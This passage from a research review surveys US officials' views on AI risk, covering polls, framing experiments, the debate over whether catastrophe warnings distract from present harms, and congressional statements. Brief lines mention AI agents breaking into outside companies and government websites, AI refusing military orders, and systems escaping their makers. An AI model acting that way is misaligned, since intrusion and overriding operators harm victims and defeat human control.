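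Jacobson and colleagues argue that the parties could agree on AI while it was a new and vague problem, but have since divided as lobbying became better organised and proposals became stricter. If they are right, a survey of the same legislators today would probably find a larger party difference on regulation, even if overall concern has risen.

### Local officials before and after ChatGPT

Hatz and colleagues used random samples drawn by CivicPulse, a non-profit that surveys state and local officials. The respondents held elected office in counties, municipalities and townships with more than 1,000 residents. Over the two years, 57% were Republicans and 36% were Democrats, counting independents who leaned towards a party. Most were white men, and more than half were born in 1960 or earlier.

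The researchers asked how AI would affect the respondents' own communities and the wider world between 2025 and 2050. To keep the survey short, each person saw a random selection of the questions. These are the most common negative expectations, with both years combined:

| Expected effect of AI | Share of local officials |
|---|---|
| More surveillance | 83% |
| More misinformation | 69% |
| Worse data privacy and security | 64% |
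| More political polarisation | 59% |
| A higher probability of war between great powers | 56% |
| Weaker US democracy | 53% |
| More international conflict | 49% |
| Fewer jobs | 48% |

Most officials also expected some improvements, including more innovation in the United States (62%) and better local transport and infrastructure (51%). The paper has some inconsistencies. For example, the share expecting worse mental health is 63% in its summary but 49% in its results section. Small differences between the percentages deserve little weight.

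Officials said whether they expected AI to increase or decrease surveillance, not whether they would mind, so the 83% figure doesn't show how many were worried about it. A county commissioner who wants more cameras downtown could give the same answer as one who fears them. Hatz and colleagues treat more surveillance as a risk, and many respondents no doubt did too.

Officials were much less sure about bias. When they forecast AI's effect on bias and discrimination in their own community, 21% answered "don't know" and 28% took the middle option. The remaining 51% or so expected a change, so at most about 51% expected more discrimination. Some may have hoped that software would be fairer than people. Others may never have seen an AI system make decisions about local residents, or may not have known that one was.

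The survey question closest to catastrophic risk was about war between great powers. A majority thought AI would make such a war more likely, although 24% said they did not know. More educated officials were less worried about this and more likely to expect surveillance. None of the 17 forecasts was about human extinction or loss of control, so the survey does not show whether local officials worried about either.

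### Policing and the courts

Local officials also rated possible federal policies, including two on criminal justice. A majority (55%) supported stricter requirements for AI in judicial decisions such as parole and sentencing. More officials opposed than supported a ban on police use of facial recognition. Each official saw only five of the 15 policies, so roughly 320 to 350 people answered each question, and the margin of error is about five percentage points.

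The two answers are compatible. An official may want rules for software that influences a prison sentence and still want the police to be able to identify a suspect from a photograph. An official who opposes a ban may also support other limits, such as a warrant requirement. But the opposition to a ban suggests that many of the officials who expected more surveillance were willing to accept some of it.

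The parties differed more on the courts than on facial recognition. On a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", Republicans' support for rules on parole and sentencing was about 0.8 points lower than Democrats' in 2022, after adjusting for age, education and other characteristics. On the facial recognition ban, the difference was about 0.3 points, small enough to be due to chance. Among state legislators, by contrast, the party gap on police AI was wide. One likely reason is that a ban is drastic, so Democrats who see serious risks in police AI may still prefer to regulate it.

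Support was higher for some broader policies. Stricter data privacy rules had 80% support, and 72% wanted regulation to ensure that AI systems in use are safe, robust and fair. A smaller majority, 52%, favoured checking hiring software for bias, so a broad goal was again more popular than a specific rule.

### What changed in a year

The clearest change between 2022 and 2023 was in support for regulation. The share of local officials who agreed that the government should regulate AI rose from 56% to 74%. It rose from 43% to 68% among Republicans and from 75% to 84% among Democrats. The difference between the two parties' increases narrowly missed statistical significance, so the parties may not have converged as much as these percentages suggest.

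Officials also became more pessimistic about AI's overall effect up to 2100. In 2022, 37% expected it to be positive and 35% negative. A year later, 22% expected it to be positive and 55% negative. This question was also part of an experiment, which makes it a less straightforward measure of opinion than the others.

Whether their more specific expectations changed depends on how one treats "don't know" answers. In their main analysis, Hatz and colleagues counted these answers as neutral and found no significant change in any of the 17 forecasts. When they instead used respondents' other answers to estimate the missing opinions, they found greater pessimism in 2023 about jobs, quality of life, the economy, democracy and misinformation. Support for regulation was stronger in 2023 in both analyses.

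ChatGPT is an obvious explanation for the change, but the survey cannot prove it, because different people answered each year and other AI products, news coverage and political debate could also have influenced them. Still, a rise as large as 18 points in one year is a good reason not to assume that officials who answered in 2021 or 2022 would give the same answers now.

Despite the growing support for regulation, 57% of local officials over the two years thought their local government was unlikely to have to make decisions about AI in the next few years, and a little over half felt too poorly informed to make them. This is a problem for civil uses in particular, because local governments oversee many police forces, and a council that approves a camera contract may be making a decision about AI without thinking of it as one.

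Democratic and Republican officials made similar forecasts about most harms from AI, but Democrats were more supportive of nearly every AI policy. The gap was largest on economic measures such as universal basic income and higher corporate taxes, which the parties already disagree about for reasons unrelated to AI.

An earlier survey by Horowitz and Kahn (2021) covered 690 local officials and focused on particular uses of AI, such as self-driving vehicles and autonomous surgery. Hatz and colleagues report that approval varied widely by use. Jacobson and colleagues add that officials in both parties supported using AI to plan for natural disasters. A general question about whether officials support or fear AI would miss this variation.

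### Congressional aides

Punchbowl News, which covers Congress, publishes The Canvass, a regular survey of senior congressional aides. The public affairs firm LSG runs it online, and respondents include chiefs of staff, legislative directors and communications directors.

Most of Punchbowl News' recent survey questions on AI ask for predictions. In *The Canvass Capitol Hill November 2025 Edition* (2025), 85 aides, 41 of them Democratic and 44 Republican, said how likely Congress was to pass various kinds of legislation in 2026. 25% thought it likely to pass "preemption of state AI rules", a federal law overriding the states' own. Republicans were more likely to expect this (38%) than Democrats (11%). 23% expected legislation to limit semiconductor exports, a way to slow a rival's progress in AI, and 19% did not know.

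Expectations were even lower in April 2026, when aides answered the question "How likely or unlikely is each of the following to pass the 119th Congress?" for Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill*. Only 11% thought a "federal AI framework" was likely to pass (5% of Democrats and 18% of Republicans), while 43% thought protections for children online were. The results slide does not give the number of respondents.

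In an edition of Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* from May 2024 or earlier, 13% of aides expected Congress to pass AI regulation that year.

The forecasts suggest that the people closest to the legislative process saw little chance of a general AI law, whichever risks it addressed. A low forecast is not a sign of low concern, since an aide may be very worried about AI and still doubt that a bill can pass.

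CNCT's Capitol Pulse is another survey of congressional staff. HillFaith's *Most Congressional Aides Want Fed/State Mix of AI Regs*, an article on a website for congressional staff, reports that 57% supported a combination of federal and state rules on AI, while 37% wanted only federal regulation. Support for the mix was almost identical among Republican and Democratic aides, even though President Trump was pressing for a law that would exclude most state regulation. The Institute for Family Studies' *New Survey Reveals Majority of Congressional Aides Favor Federal-State Hybrid for AI* covered the result on 3 February 2026.

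In an undated Capitol Pulse survey, 86% of aides said that government, not private industry, should regulate AI. HillFaith's *Congressional Aides Nearly Unanimous Feds Should Regulate AI* gives the figure as 96% for Democratic aides and 77% for Republican aides. In the state survey, too, very few legislators of either party favoured leaving regulation to companies.

There are reasons to be cautious about both Capitol Pulse results. HillFaith gives neither the number of respondents nor the full wording of the questions. According to its articles, aides supported a "reasonable combination" of federal and state rules. If the questionnaire used that phrase, it would have made the option more attractive. The overall figure of 86% in favour of government regulation is also inconsistent with HillFaith's breakdown by age, which has 88% of aides over 30 and 94% of younger aides in favour.

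Other questions concern the economics of AI. HillFaith's *Dem Aides Lead Opposition to Govt. AI Equity Stakes* reports another undated survey, in which 63% of aides opposed government ownership of shares in AI companies. In November 2025, Punchbowl News found that 75% of senior aides were concerned about further layoffs at large American companies, but its question did not mention AI as a cause.

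None of these results shows whether aides worry more about catastrophe, foreign rivals or biased decisions. The Canvass could easily include a question about this. Punchbowl News' *The Canvass 2025* (2025), a review of that year's surveys, includes a question on how concerned each aide's member of Congress was about new tariffs, but no equivalent question about AI.

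## Experiments on whether warnings of catastrophe crowd out present harms

Many critics of the AI industry argue that warnings of human extinction draw attention away from people whom AI systems already harm, a claim known as the distraction argument. Surveys cannot show whether officials who worry more about one AI risk do less about another. The best test would give officials different messages at random and record what they did. Nobody appears to have tried this with warnings of catastrophe, but two studies come close. Schiff and Schiff (2023), in *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting*, emailed US state legislators about AI, but none of the emails was about catastrophe. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, showed headlines about catastrophe to members of the public rather than officials.

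### The distraction argument

In its simplest form, the argument runs:

1. Officials have limited time, staff and money for AI.
2. Talk of catastrophe takes up some of these resources.
3. Officials would otherwise have spent them on bias and other present harms.
4. Therefore, officials neglect present harms more than they would without the talk of catastrophe.

The third step is the most doubtful. The time could come from farm policy or road safety instead, or fear of catastrophe could persuade a committee to spend more time on AI as a whole. Calling it a "distraction" also assumes that present harms deserved the time more, which depends partly on how likely a catastrophe is.

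The journal *Nature* argued in a 2023 editorial that warnings of AI catastrophe distract from present harms. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and Nick Clegg, then a senior executive at Meta, made the same argument, according to Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*. Hanna and Bender, in *Theoretical AI Harms Are a Distraction*, want research and policy to focus on not using AI to hurt people. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, a committee of Britain's House of Lords also concluded that fears for human existence are exaggerated and must not distract policymakers from more immediate issues.

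These critics are concerned about different harms. Emily Bender told the BBC that company warnings distract from environmental destruction and the exploitation of workers, according to Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026). Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, is concerned about data centres and the use of AI in war. The Lords committee included cyberattacks, terrorist content and disinformation among its near-term risks, and these are largely security problems. Someone could agree that warnings of catastrophe distract from present harms and still not want officials to spend more time on biased policing.

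Some critics add that AI companies cause the distraction on purpose. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy*, contrasts them with the cigarette makers of the 1950s, who responded to evidence against their product by calling for more research. He argues that AI companies instead fill the debate with possible future risks. Swoboda and colleagues draw the opposite lesson from tobacco. They argue that companies usually play down the dangers of their products, and that a company that frightens policymakers is likely to get more regulation. Both arguments are about companies' motives, which are a poor guide to how officials respond.

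The crowding-out argument is more convincing about institutions than about individuals, because a person can worry about both kinds of harm at once but an agency can hire only one person for each post. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* describes the worry that speculative future risks will draw away talent, funding and attention, leading to "deferred justice", where fairness has to wait until those risks have been dealt with.

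If a new government AI office hires specialists in biological weapons and cyberattacks, they will probably design tests for those dangers. The office may have nobody who can check whether a benefits algorithm treats claimants fairly, even if everyone there thinks discrimination is a serious problem.

AlgorithmWatch, the campaign group where Kayser-Bril is head of journalism, makes a milder version of this argument in *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025). It accepts that long-term risks are serious, and objects only to the "outsized attention" that AGI and superintelligence get while existing models already need governing.

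### The reply that both concerns can grow

Opponents of the crowding-out argument think that concern about one AI risk usually increases concern about others. Swoboda and colleagues point out that rules for today's systems may also make a later catastrophe less likely. They doubt some critics' claim that talk of extinction caused the rise in AI investment. The release of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the investment and the fear.

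They concede that some trade-offs are real. For example, removing biased material from training data might be a priority for someone worried about discrimination but do little to prevent extinction. Risto Uuk, one of the paper's authors, works for the Future of Life Institute, the campaign group that funded IST's survey of national security officials.

In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, Price (2023) answers *Nature* differently. He accepts that time and money are finite, but argues that the more disastrous a possible failure is, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. He thinks extinction caused by AI is far too likely to ignore. If he is right, some shift of attention towards catastrophe could be justified, even if it set back work on present harms. Price objects more to calling this shift a "distraction" than to the claim that it happens.

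### An experiment on state legislators

Daniel and Kaylyn Schiff, who also worked on the survey of state legislators described earlier, ran their experiment in late 2021. With an AI think tank, they emailed more than 7,300 state legislative offices to invite them to a webinar on AI policy. They randomly assigned each office one of six emails, which combined three kinds of content with two frames. The content was a story, expert information with fact sheets, or, for the control group, background about the think tank. The frame, meaning the side of AI that the email emphasised, was either economic and international competition or ethics.

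One story was about growing competition between the United States and China. Another was about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition. The researchers recorded whether each office clicked on the story or fact sheet, and registered for or attended the webinar.

Expert information increased engagement by 28% compared with the control emails, and stories increased it by 34%. These are relative increases, so if 10 in every 100 control offices had engaged, a 34% increase would bring the number to about 13. Offices were more responsive in well-resourced legislatures and in states with less experience with AI policy.

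Legislators were as interested in the ethics frame as in the competition frame, and Schiff and Schiff report that this was true regardless of party. A small difference could have gone undetected, however. If 10% of offices responded and each frame went to half of all offices, the margin of error on the difference would be about 1.4 percentage points, or a seventh of the response rate.

The result is encouraging for people who campaign on present harms, since a wrongful arrest could attract as much interest as rivalry with China. Measuring clicks also has an advantage over surveys, because a click shows some attention and not just a stated opinion. But an aide can click a link in a second, and the experiment did not track what legislators did afterwards.

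The experiment also could not measure crowding out, because each office saw only one frame and the researchers did not check whether reading about China made anyone less interested in wrongful arrests. The lack of a catastrophe email fits the debate at the time. Even after ChatGPT's release, Schiff (2024), in *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, listed the economic, geopolitical and ethical frames as especially prominent in AI policy.

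### Experiments on the public

Hoes and Gilardi tested the distraction argument directly in three online experiments in 2024:

| Study | Date | Participants |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 February | 3,000 in the United States |
| 2 | 21 May | 1,500 in the United States and 1,500 in Britain |
| 3 | 13 June | 4,800 in the United States |

The researchers recruited participants through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and balanced the samples by sex and political ideology. They randomly assigned participants to four groups. Three groups each read five headlines with short introductions on a single topic, which was AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits. The control group read none. The headlines came from real articles, and ChatGPT had rewritten them in the style of *The New York Times* so that they differed in content but not in tone.

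Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely the outcomes were within ten years, and how large their impact would be. The table gives the average effect of reading the existential-risk headlines. The p-values are adjusted for the large number of hypotheses tested, and researchers usually treat an effect as statistically significant if its p-value is below 0.05.

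| What participants rated | Study | Scale | Effect | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2 | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
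| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 2 | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Headlines about existential risk made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, but didn't consistently reduce their concern about immediate harms. In the first study, the headlines raised concern about both, perhaps because a story about very powerful AI makes other kinds of damage seem more plausible.

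The exception is the 0.42-point fall in the perceived impact of immediate harms in the second study, which narrowly missed significance after adjustment. It did not recur in the third study, where the published figures imply a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.2 to 0.4 points for the change. That rules out a large fall among the Americans in that sample. However, the second study included British participants and asked each person to rate one statement of each kind, while the third asked Americans to rate all of them.

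Participants in all four groups of the third study considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) came to a similar conclusion in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, which tested messages on 1,063 people. Concern rose when the messages were about jobs, relationships or mental health. The researchers, several of whom work for advocacy groups, argue that extinction warnings have failed to mobilise the public. National security officials may react differently, since many of those who answered IST's survey already took loss of control seriously.

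### Why public opinion does not settle the question

*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, cites Hoes and Gilardi's experiments as proof that the claim that long-term risks distract from present ones "simply is not true". Hoes was more careful, telling the University of Zurich that discussion of long-term risks does "not automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present ones.

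Participants rated dangers on a scale and could give every one a 10, but a committee with time for only one hearing must choose its subject. The studies also measured reactions to a handful of headlines, while an official may hear the same warning from lobbyists, advisers and colleagues for years.

Research on other threats suggests that attention to a problem can fall without people worrying less about it. In *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry*, Sisco, Constantino and colleagues (2023) used the COVID-19 pandemic as a natural experiment in the United States, Italy and China. They compared people's reported worries with the attention that different threats received from individuals, on Twitter and in the news. As attention to COVID-19 and worry about it rose, attention to climate change fell, but worry about climate change did not. If warnings of AI catastrophe have a similar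 effect, people could remain just as worried about biased algorithms while the subject disappears from the news and from committee agendas. However, a pandemic is a far bigger shock than open letters about AI, and catastrophic and present AI risks are more closely related than a virus and the climate.

Public opinion also has a limited influence on what officials work on. *How Do State Lawmakers Decide What to Prioritize?* (2025), from New York University's research centre CSMaP, reports that state legislators respond to both constituents and national politicians, and more strongly to politically engaged partisans in their own states. On AI, Schiff (2022), in *Setting the Agenda for AI*, found that experts dominated the agenda and that the American public did not play a key role in directing federal attention to social and ethical questions. Even if warnings of catastrophe did not distract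 voters from present harms, officials' priorities could still change if they listened to different experts.

### Evidence from policy, funding and research

A 2023 review by Grunewald, which Swoboda and colleagues rely on, was an early attempt to compare the distraction argument with events. During the period it covered, when extinction warnings first became prominent, Google searches for AI ethics and related harms held steady or rose, and AI ethics organisations continued to receive funding. President Biden's executive order of October 2023, since revoked, addressed bias, fraud and job losses. Britain's AI Safety Summit that autumn emphasised existential risk, but Swoboda and colleagues think this is to be expected at an international meeting, just as climate summits prioritise global warming over air pollution.

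This is reasonable evidence against the most dramatic version of the argument, that talk of extinction drives present harms off the agenda within months. It provides little evidence about slower effects, since a foundation may plan its grants a year or more ahead. It also cannot show what would have happened without the warnings. ChatGPT increased interest in nearly everything about AI, so work on bias could have grown, but less than it would have otherwise. The review is now three years old, so it does not cover the extinction warnings of 2026.

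Policymakers can neglect present harms for reasons other than talk of catastrophe. In his 2022 dissertation, which covers the years before ChatGPT, Schiff found that ethics received a good deal of attention in American AI policy, but that officials often treated it superficially, as part of economic innovation or competition with other countries. Schiff adds in *Looking through a policy window with tinted glasses* that broad statements about ethics often did not lead to specific policies. He suggests that some solutions may have been technically difficult or politically unacceptable, and that agencies were limited in what they could do. These obstacles would remain even if nobody warned of extinction. Rivalry with China may well have drawn more of officials' attention away from present harms than warnings of catastrophe did.

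*The Algorithmic Blind Spot* (2026) compares research on algorithmic bias with research on the moral status and rights of robots. It finds that the two fields publish at similar levels but differ substantially in funding and policy uptake, and concludes that institutional priorities do not match documented harms. The paper acknowledges that this does not prove one subject displaces the other. The result is at most an analogy for warnings of catastrophe, since robot rights are a different subject.

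Counts of research papers show no obvious displacement either. *Mind the Gap!* identified 2,874 papers purely on AI safety and 2,959 purely on ethics at 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. However, the sample included conferences devoted to ethics, and "safety" covered technical reliability as well as existential risk. About 83% of collaborations were between researchers in the same camp, so few people seem to divide their time between the two subjects. The camps may still compete for grants and new researchers.

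No experiment from 2025 or 2026 seems to have tested whether warnings of catastrophe crowd out concern about present harms among officials or their aides. The closest recent study, by Hatz and colleagues, is mainly a survey, with responses from 2022 and 2023.

### What a decisive test would measure

Researchers could test the argument on legislators with an experiment like one run by the political scientist Adam Zelizer. In the Niskanen Center interview *Policymakers follow informed expertise*, he describes working for a caucus in a southern state legislature and briefing about 75 legislators in person. He prepared briefings on 16 real bills and chose four at random for each legislator to see how information changed their positions.

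A similar study of AI could assign offices at random to a briefing on catastrophe, on biased government systems, on both, or on an unrelated subject. Over perhaps a year, researchers would record how many staff hours each office spent on present harms, along with its hearings, bills, budget requests and choice of expert witnesses. The main comparison would be between the offices briefed only on catastrophe and those briefed on the unrelated subject. If the first group averaged 15 hours on present harms and the second averaged 20, the warning would have crowded out five hours per office.

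The study should measure the hours spent on each subject as well as its share of the total. Suppose a briefing on catastrophic risk increased an office's total time on AI from 30 hours to 45, while time on present harms stayed at 20. The share spent on present harms would fall from 67% to 44%. Recording time on subjects other than AI would show where the extra 15 hours came from.

Legislators talk to one another and share committees, so a briefing for one could influence the others. Giving all members of a committee or local council the same briefing would reduce this problem, but the study would need many committees or councils. Agency budgets are even harder to study experimentally, because governments are unlikely to let researchers randomise them.

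The best available way to test for crowding out in budgets may be to study what happens after a sudden, well-publicised warning. One candidate is the resignation of the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon in September 2026 over fears that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Researchers could compare spending and staffing for work on bias before and after his resignation, both in agencies that took up the warning and in similar ones that did not. But Common Dreams reported at the time that critics were accusing Congress of doing nothing about AI regulation. If officials ignored the warning, it would not have diverted resources from other work.

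## What members of Congress say in hearings and public statements

Congress has passed no law in response to Coxon's resignation, but its members have said a lot about it. The public record of their speeches, posts and questions to witnesses covers far more of Congress than the surveys of its staff do. But what members say can depend on the occasion. A senator may warn about China because the committee's subject is China, or post about superintelligence because it is in the news that week. Silence is even harder to interpret, since many members leave technical subjects to colleagues.

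### The Senate hearings of 2023 and 2024

Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, analysed six "Oversight of AI" hearings that a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024 under its Democratic chair, Richard Blumenthal. Three were about rules for AI in general, and the others dealt with journalism, election deepfakes and the views of industry insiders. Leach grouped passages from about 15 hours of testimony into themes to find beliefs about AI that witnesses and senators shared.

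She writes that the participants "overwhelmingly represent the technology industry" and puts the industry's share at ten of sixteen. But her appendix lists 21 witnesses, and she classes only eight purely as industry representatives, including Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Brad Smith of Microsoft. Another five had some other tie to the industry, past or present. Counting them brings the total to 13 of 21, or 62%, which is close to her ten of sixteen. However, the five include Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethics researcher who used to work at Google, and William Saunders, who had left OpenAI, and neither was there to speak for a company.

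One of the three shared beliefs Leach found was that AI will bring tremendous benefits. Altman told senators that OpenAI's tools might one day help cure cancer, but that its current systems could not. At a later hearing, Blumenthal listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses" without that qualification.

Some senators also believed that AI is inevitable. Senator Cory Booker, a Democrat, and NVIDIA's chief scientist both said that the genie was out of the bottle. Blumenthal, who thought superhuman AI might be only a couple of years away, compared the industry to a gold rush and did not expect anyone to pause it.

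Leach uses the term "AI nationalism" for the belief that American companies build technology that carries American values and that strict regulation is foreign to the country. One chief executive warned senators against copying China's state-driven approach. Senator Chris Coons, a Democrat, worried that Chinese AI would reinforce the values of the Communist Party and wanted to promote AI that strengthens open societies.

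According to Leach, these beliefs drew attention away from harms that AI already causes, such as discrimination, automated scams against older people and environmental damage in Black communities. This resembles the distraction argument, but she sees the main distraction as the promise of future benefits rather than the fear of extinction.

Her evidence for this is fairly thin. She quotes representative examples but doesn't count how many passages expressed each belief, or how many dealt with present harms. Two of the six hearings, on journalism and election deepfakes, were about problems that had already begun. The witness list is stronger evidence. No witness represented a police force, a public defender's office or a civil rights organisation, so senators were unlikely to hear much about wrongful arrests or biased risk scores.

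The conclusion also depends on Leach's skepticism about AI. She considers "AI" partly a marketing term, argues that models copy and predict without learning or understanding, and says the technology "will never live up to" the industry's hype. If she is right, a senator who asks about superhuman AI is wasting time that could go to real victims. Anyone who expects such systems would consider the question overdue. AI agents have since broken into outside companies and government websites, which makes warnings about future capabilities harder to dismiss as hype.

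Leach also argues that Blumenthal's belief in inevitability led him to conclude that legislation would not meaningfully shape AI's development. Yet in September 2025 Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Senate, 2025), which would require government testing of the most powerful models. Blumenthal may have thought a pause was impossible but still wanted strict rules.

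### Attempts to sort every member

Hearings reveal little about members who do not attend, so several people have tried to track the statements of all 535 members of Congress.

A tracker from January 2026 used AI models, at a cost of a few hundred dollars, to assess what members of Congress had said about AI. Claude searched the web for each member's statements, and GPT-4o scored members on how seriously they took AGI, how concerned they were about existential risk and how much they focused on competition with China. Claude found no substantial quotes about AI for 151 members. Only about 20 members took AGI seriously, and they did not divide clearly by party or ideology. Most of the members most concerned about existential risk were Democrats, although the overall pattern looked mostly like noise. Most members who spoke about AI had China in mind, and the most conservative were more likely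 than the most progressive to treat competition with China as the only thing that mattered.

The tracker names 21 members who take AGI seriously and describes seven of them as mainly or only concerned about losing a race. One of the seven, the Republican Nancy Mace, said that if the United States fell behind China, "all other risks will seem tame by comparison". The tracker describes another, the Republican Bruce Westerman, as "mostly focused on winning", which leaves out his doubts about AI. He wondered whether humankind would have been better off without it, but thought it was too late to stop and that the race was on.

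Three of the members the author considered strongest on AI safety had technical training. Bill Foster used neural networks as a physicist in the 1990s, Ted Lieu has a degree in computer science, and Don Beyer enrolled in a master's programme in machine learning while in Congress. Officials may become more worried as they learn more about AI, or worried people may be more likely to study it, but three members are too few to tell which.

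The scores themselves are rough. The author only spot-checked GPT-4o's work and called the values noisy.

In June 2026 NOTUS, a news site that covers Washington, sorted members by their general attitude to AI. Its journalist used public statements and bills to classify 256 members as critical, positive or mixed. Nearly 70% of the Republicans were positive and nearly 60% of the Democrats were critical. Fewer than 15% of each party took the opposite view. (The party totals given, 134 Democrats, 118 Republicans and three independents, add up to 255.)

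The journalist emailed every member to check their classification. Ten agreed to interviews and 38 sent statements. Many Democratic offices objected to the word "critical", so the journalist moved about a dozen Democrats out of that category. Without these changes, a little under 70% of Democrats would have been classified as critical, about the same as the share of Republicans classified as positive. Only one Republican office asked for a change, saying its member was "very positive" rather than mixed.

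Dave Min, a Democrat from California, was one of those who moved. At a roundtable, he had warned that AI's effects could cause "a revolution", but in his reply to the email he praised its "tremendous innovation" before turning to safety and jobs. Both statements may be sincere. The correction process made the results fairer to members, but it also let them choose how to appear.

A larger problem is that "critical" could describe a member worried about electricity bills, job losses, children's safety or human extinction. NOTUS cites Ron Wyden, a Democratic senator, who warned that without new rules on AI the executive branch could "run roughshod over the privacy rights of Americans". He is probably in the same category as colleagues who mainly want to stop data centres.

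*Where does Congress stand on x-risk?* (Amram, 2026) builds on the January tracker and grades members on their statements about existential risk. Members get an A or a B if their statements take catastrophic risk seriously, and by Amram's count 42 senators and 120 House members do. Chris Van Hollen, who is challenging Chuck Schumer to lead the Senate Democrats, has an A, and Schumer has a B. Claude did the first round of grading. Amram then checked nearly every senator's grade but checked the House less thoroughly. He says a similar project, DConAI, covers more topics and shows support over time, though he thinks it has had less human review.

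| Tracker | What it measures | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | How seriously members take AGI and existential risk, and how much they focus on China | About 20 take AGI seriously; 151 have no substantial quotes |
| NOTUS, June 2026 | General attitude to AI | Most classified Republicans positive, most classified Democrats critical |
| Amram, November 2026 | Statements on catastrophic risk | 42 senators and 120 House members take it seriously |

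The counts of 20 members in January and 162 in November aren't directly comparable, so they don't show that concern grew eightfold in ten months. The January figure is about AGI and includes members whose only fear is that China will build it first. Amram's November figure covers members who take catastrophic risk seriously, which people can do without expecting AGI. He also counted the senators of the next Congress, so his total covers a different group of people. Later counts will also tend to be higher even if nobody has changed their mind, because a member who has warned about AI once can keep a good grade for years.

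Concern among members probably rose, given how many spoke up in September 2026. To measure the rise, someone would have to apply the same criteria to the same members twice, once using only the statements they had made by January.

None of these three trackers scores members on bias or due process, so they cannot show whether Congress cares more about catastrophe than about bias. For example, a representative who had spent years working on wrongful arrests but never mentioned superintelligence would get a poor grade from Amram and a low score in the January tracker, and NOTUS would probably call them "critical".

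### From the China committee to a roundtable on American power

In June 2025 the House committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party held a hearing on AI. Most of it was about beating China, but the newsletter Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI* reports that members of both parties also asked detailed questions about safety.

Raja Krishnamoorthi, a Democrat, said that neither American nor Chinese AI should be released "until we know it's safe". He was working on a bill to make AGI follow human values and the law. Jill Tokuda, also a Democrat, asked whether China, Russia or the United States could lose control of an advanced system. Dusty Johnson, a Republican, said the testimony had probably "scared the hell out of" many of his colleagues. Nathaniel Moran, also a Republican, asked about AI that automates AI research. Seth Moulton, a Democrat, suggested an international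 agreement like the Geneva Conventions.

These members treated rivalry with China and loss of control as parts of one problem. Winning the race would not be enough to keep the country safe if a Chinese system could escape its makers and harm Americans. Krishnamoorthi also introduced a bill with the committee's Republican chairman to ban the federal government from using Chinese models.

The alarm at the hearing was a poor predictor of legislation. Transformer reported the same week that Congress seemed ready to block state regulation of AI for ten years. The Senate later rejected the plan overwhelmingly. Republicans including Hawley, Marsha Blackburn and Rand Paul opposed it.

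A House Oversight subcommittee held a roundtable on "Artificial Intelligence and American Power" on 16 April 2026, soon after Anthropic announced Mythos. An article on a member's website, Office of Rep. Dave Min's *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), describes how widely the members' concerns varied:

| Member | Concern or interest |
|---|---|
| James Walkinshaw (Democrat) | Federal workers putting sensitive government data into chatbots |
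| William Timmons (Republican) | Pornographic images that use a person's likeness |
| John McGuire (Republican) | AI refusing to let US forces take lethal action |
| Yassamin Ansari (Democrat) | The use of AI in the war with Iran; energy and climate |
| Eric Burlison (Republican) | How congressional districts can attract AI companies |
| Eli Crane (Republican) | Whether people are "engineering our own destruction" |

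McGuire worried that a model's moral judgement would get in the way of soldiers, while Ansari objected to how the administration was using AI in a war. These concerns are nearly opposite, but a count of members "concerned about military AI" would include both.

Crane, a former Navy SEAL, asked the panel whether the AI race might destroy its participants. Robert Atkinson, the founder of a technology think tank, didn't think AI would kill everyone, but he wanted the government to seriously fund safety research. Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official, warned that the country could lose its competitive edge if Congress failed to act on national security concerns. He had also testified at the June 2025 hearing, where members attributed their alarm about superintelligence to him. The article mentions no questions about policing or the courts.

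### The alarm of September 2026

After Coxon's warning on 8 September, several current Anthropic employees said publicly that they also thought AI could kill everyone. *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) reports that dozens of members of Congress then called for urgent action. Most were Democrats, and a handful were Republicans.

Their proposals differed widely. Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, wanted a special session of Congress on AI. Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent, and Greg Casar, a House Democrat, planned a bill to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. Moran was more cautious, calling for "prudent policymaking" and saying the country needed AI "to flourish", although he had already sponsored a bill with Lieu to require a kill switch.

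In a newsletter titled *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Senator Adam Schiff (2026) wrote that he had heard about an "existential threat to humankind" for years because many AI companies are in his home state of California. He was not sure that all his colleagues had been listening to experts. He wanted a law to put independent monitors inside AI companies.

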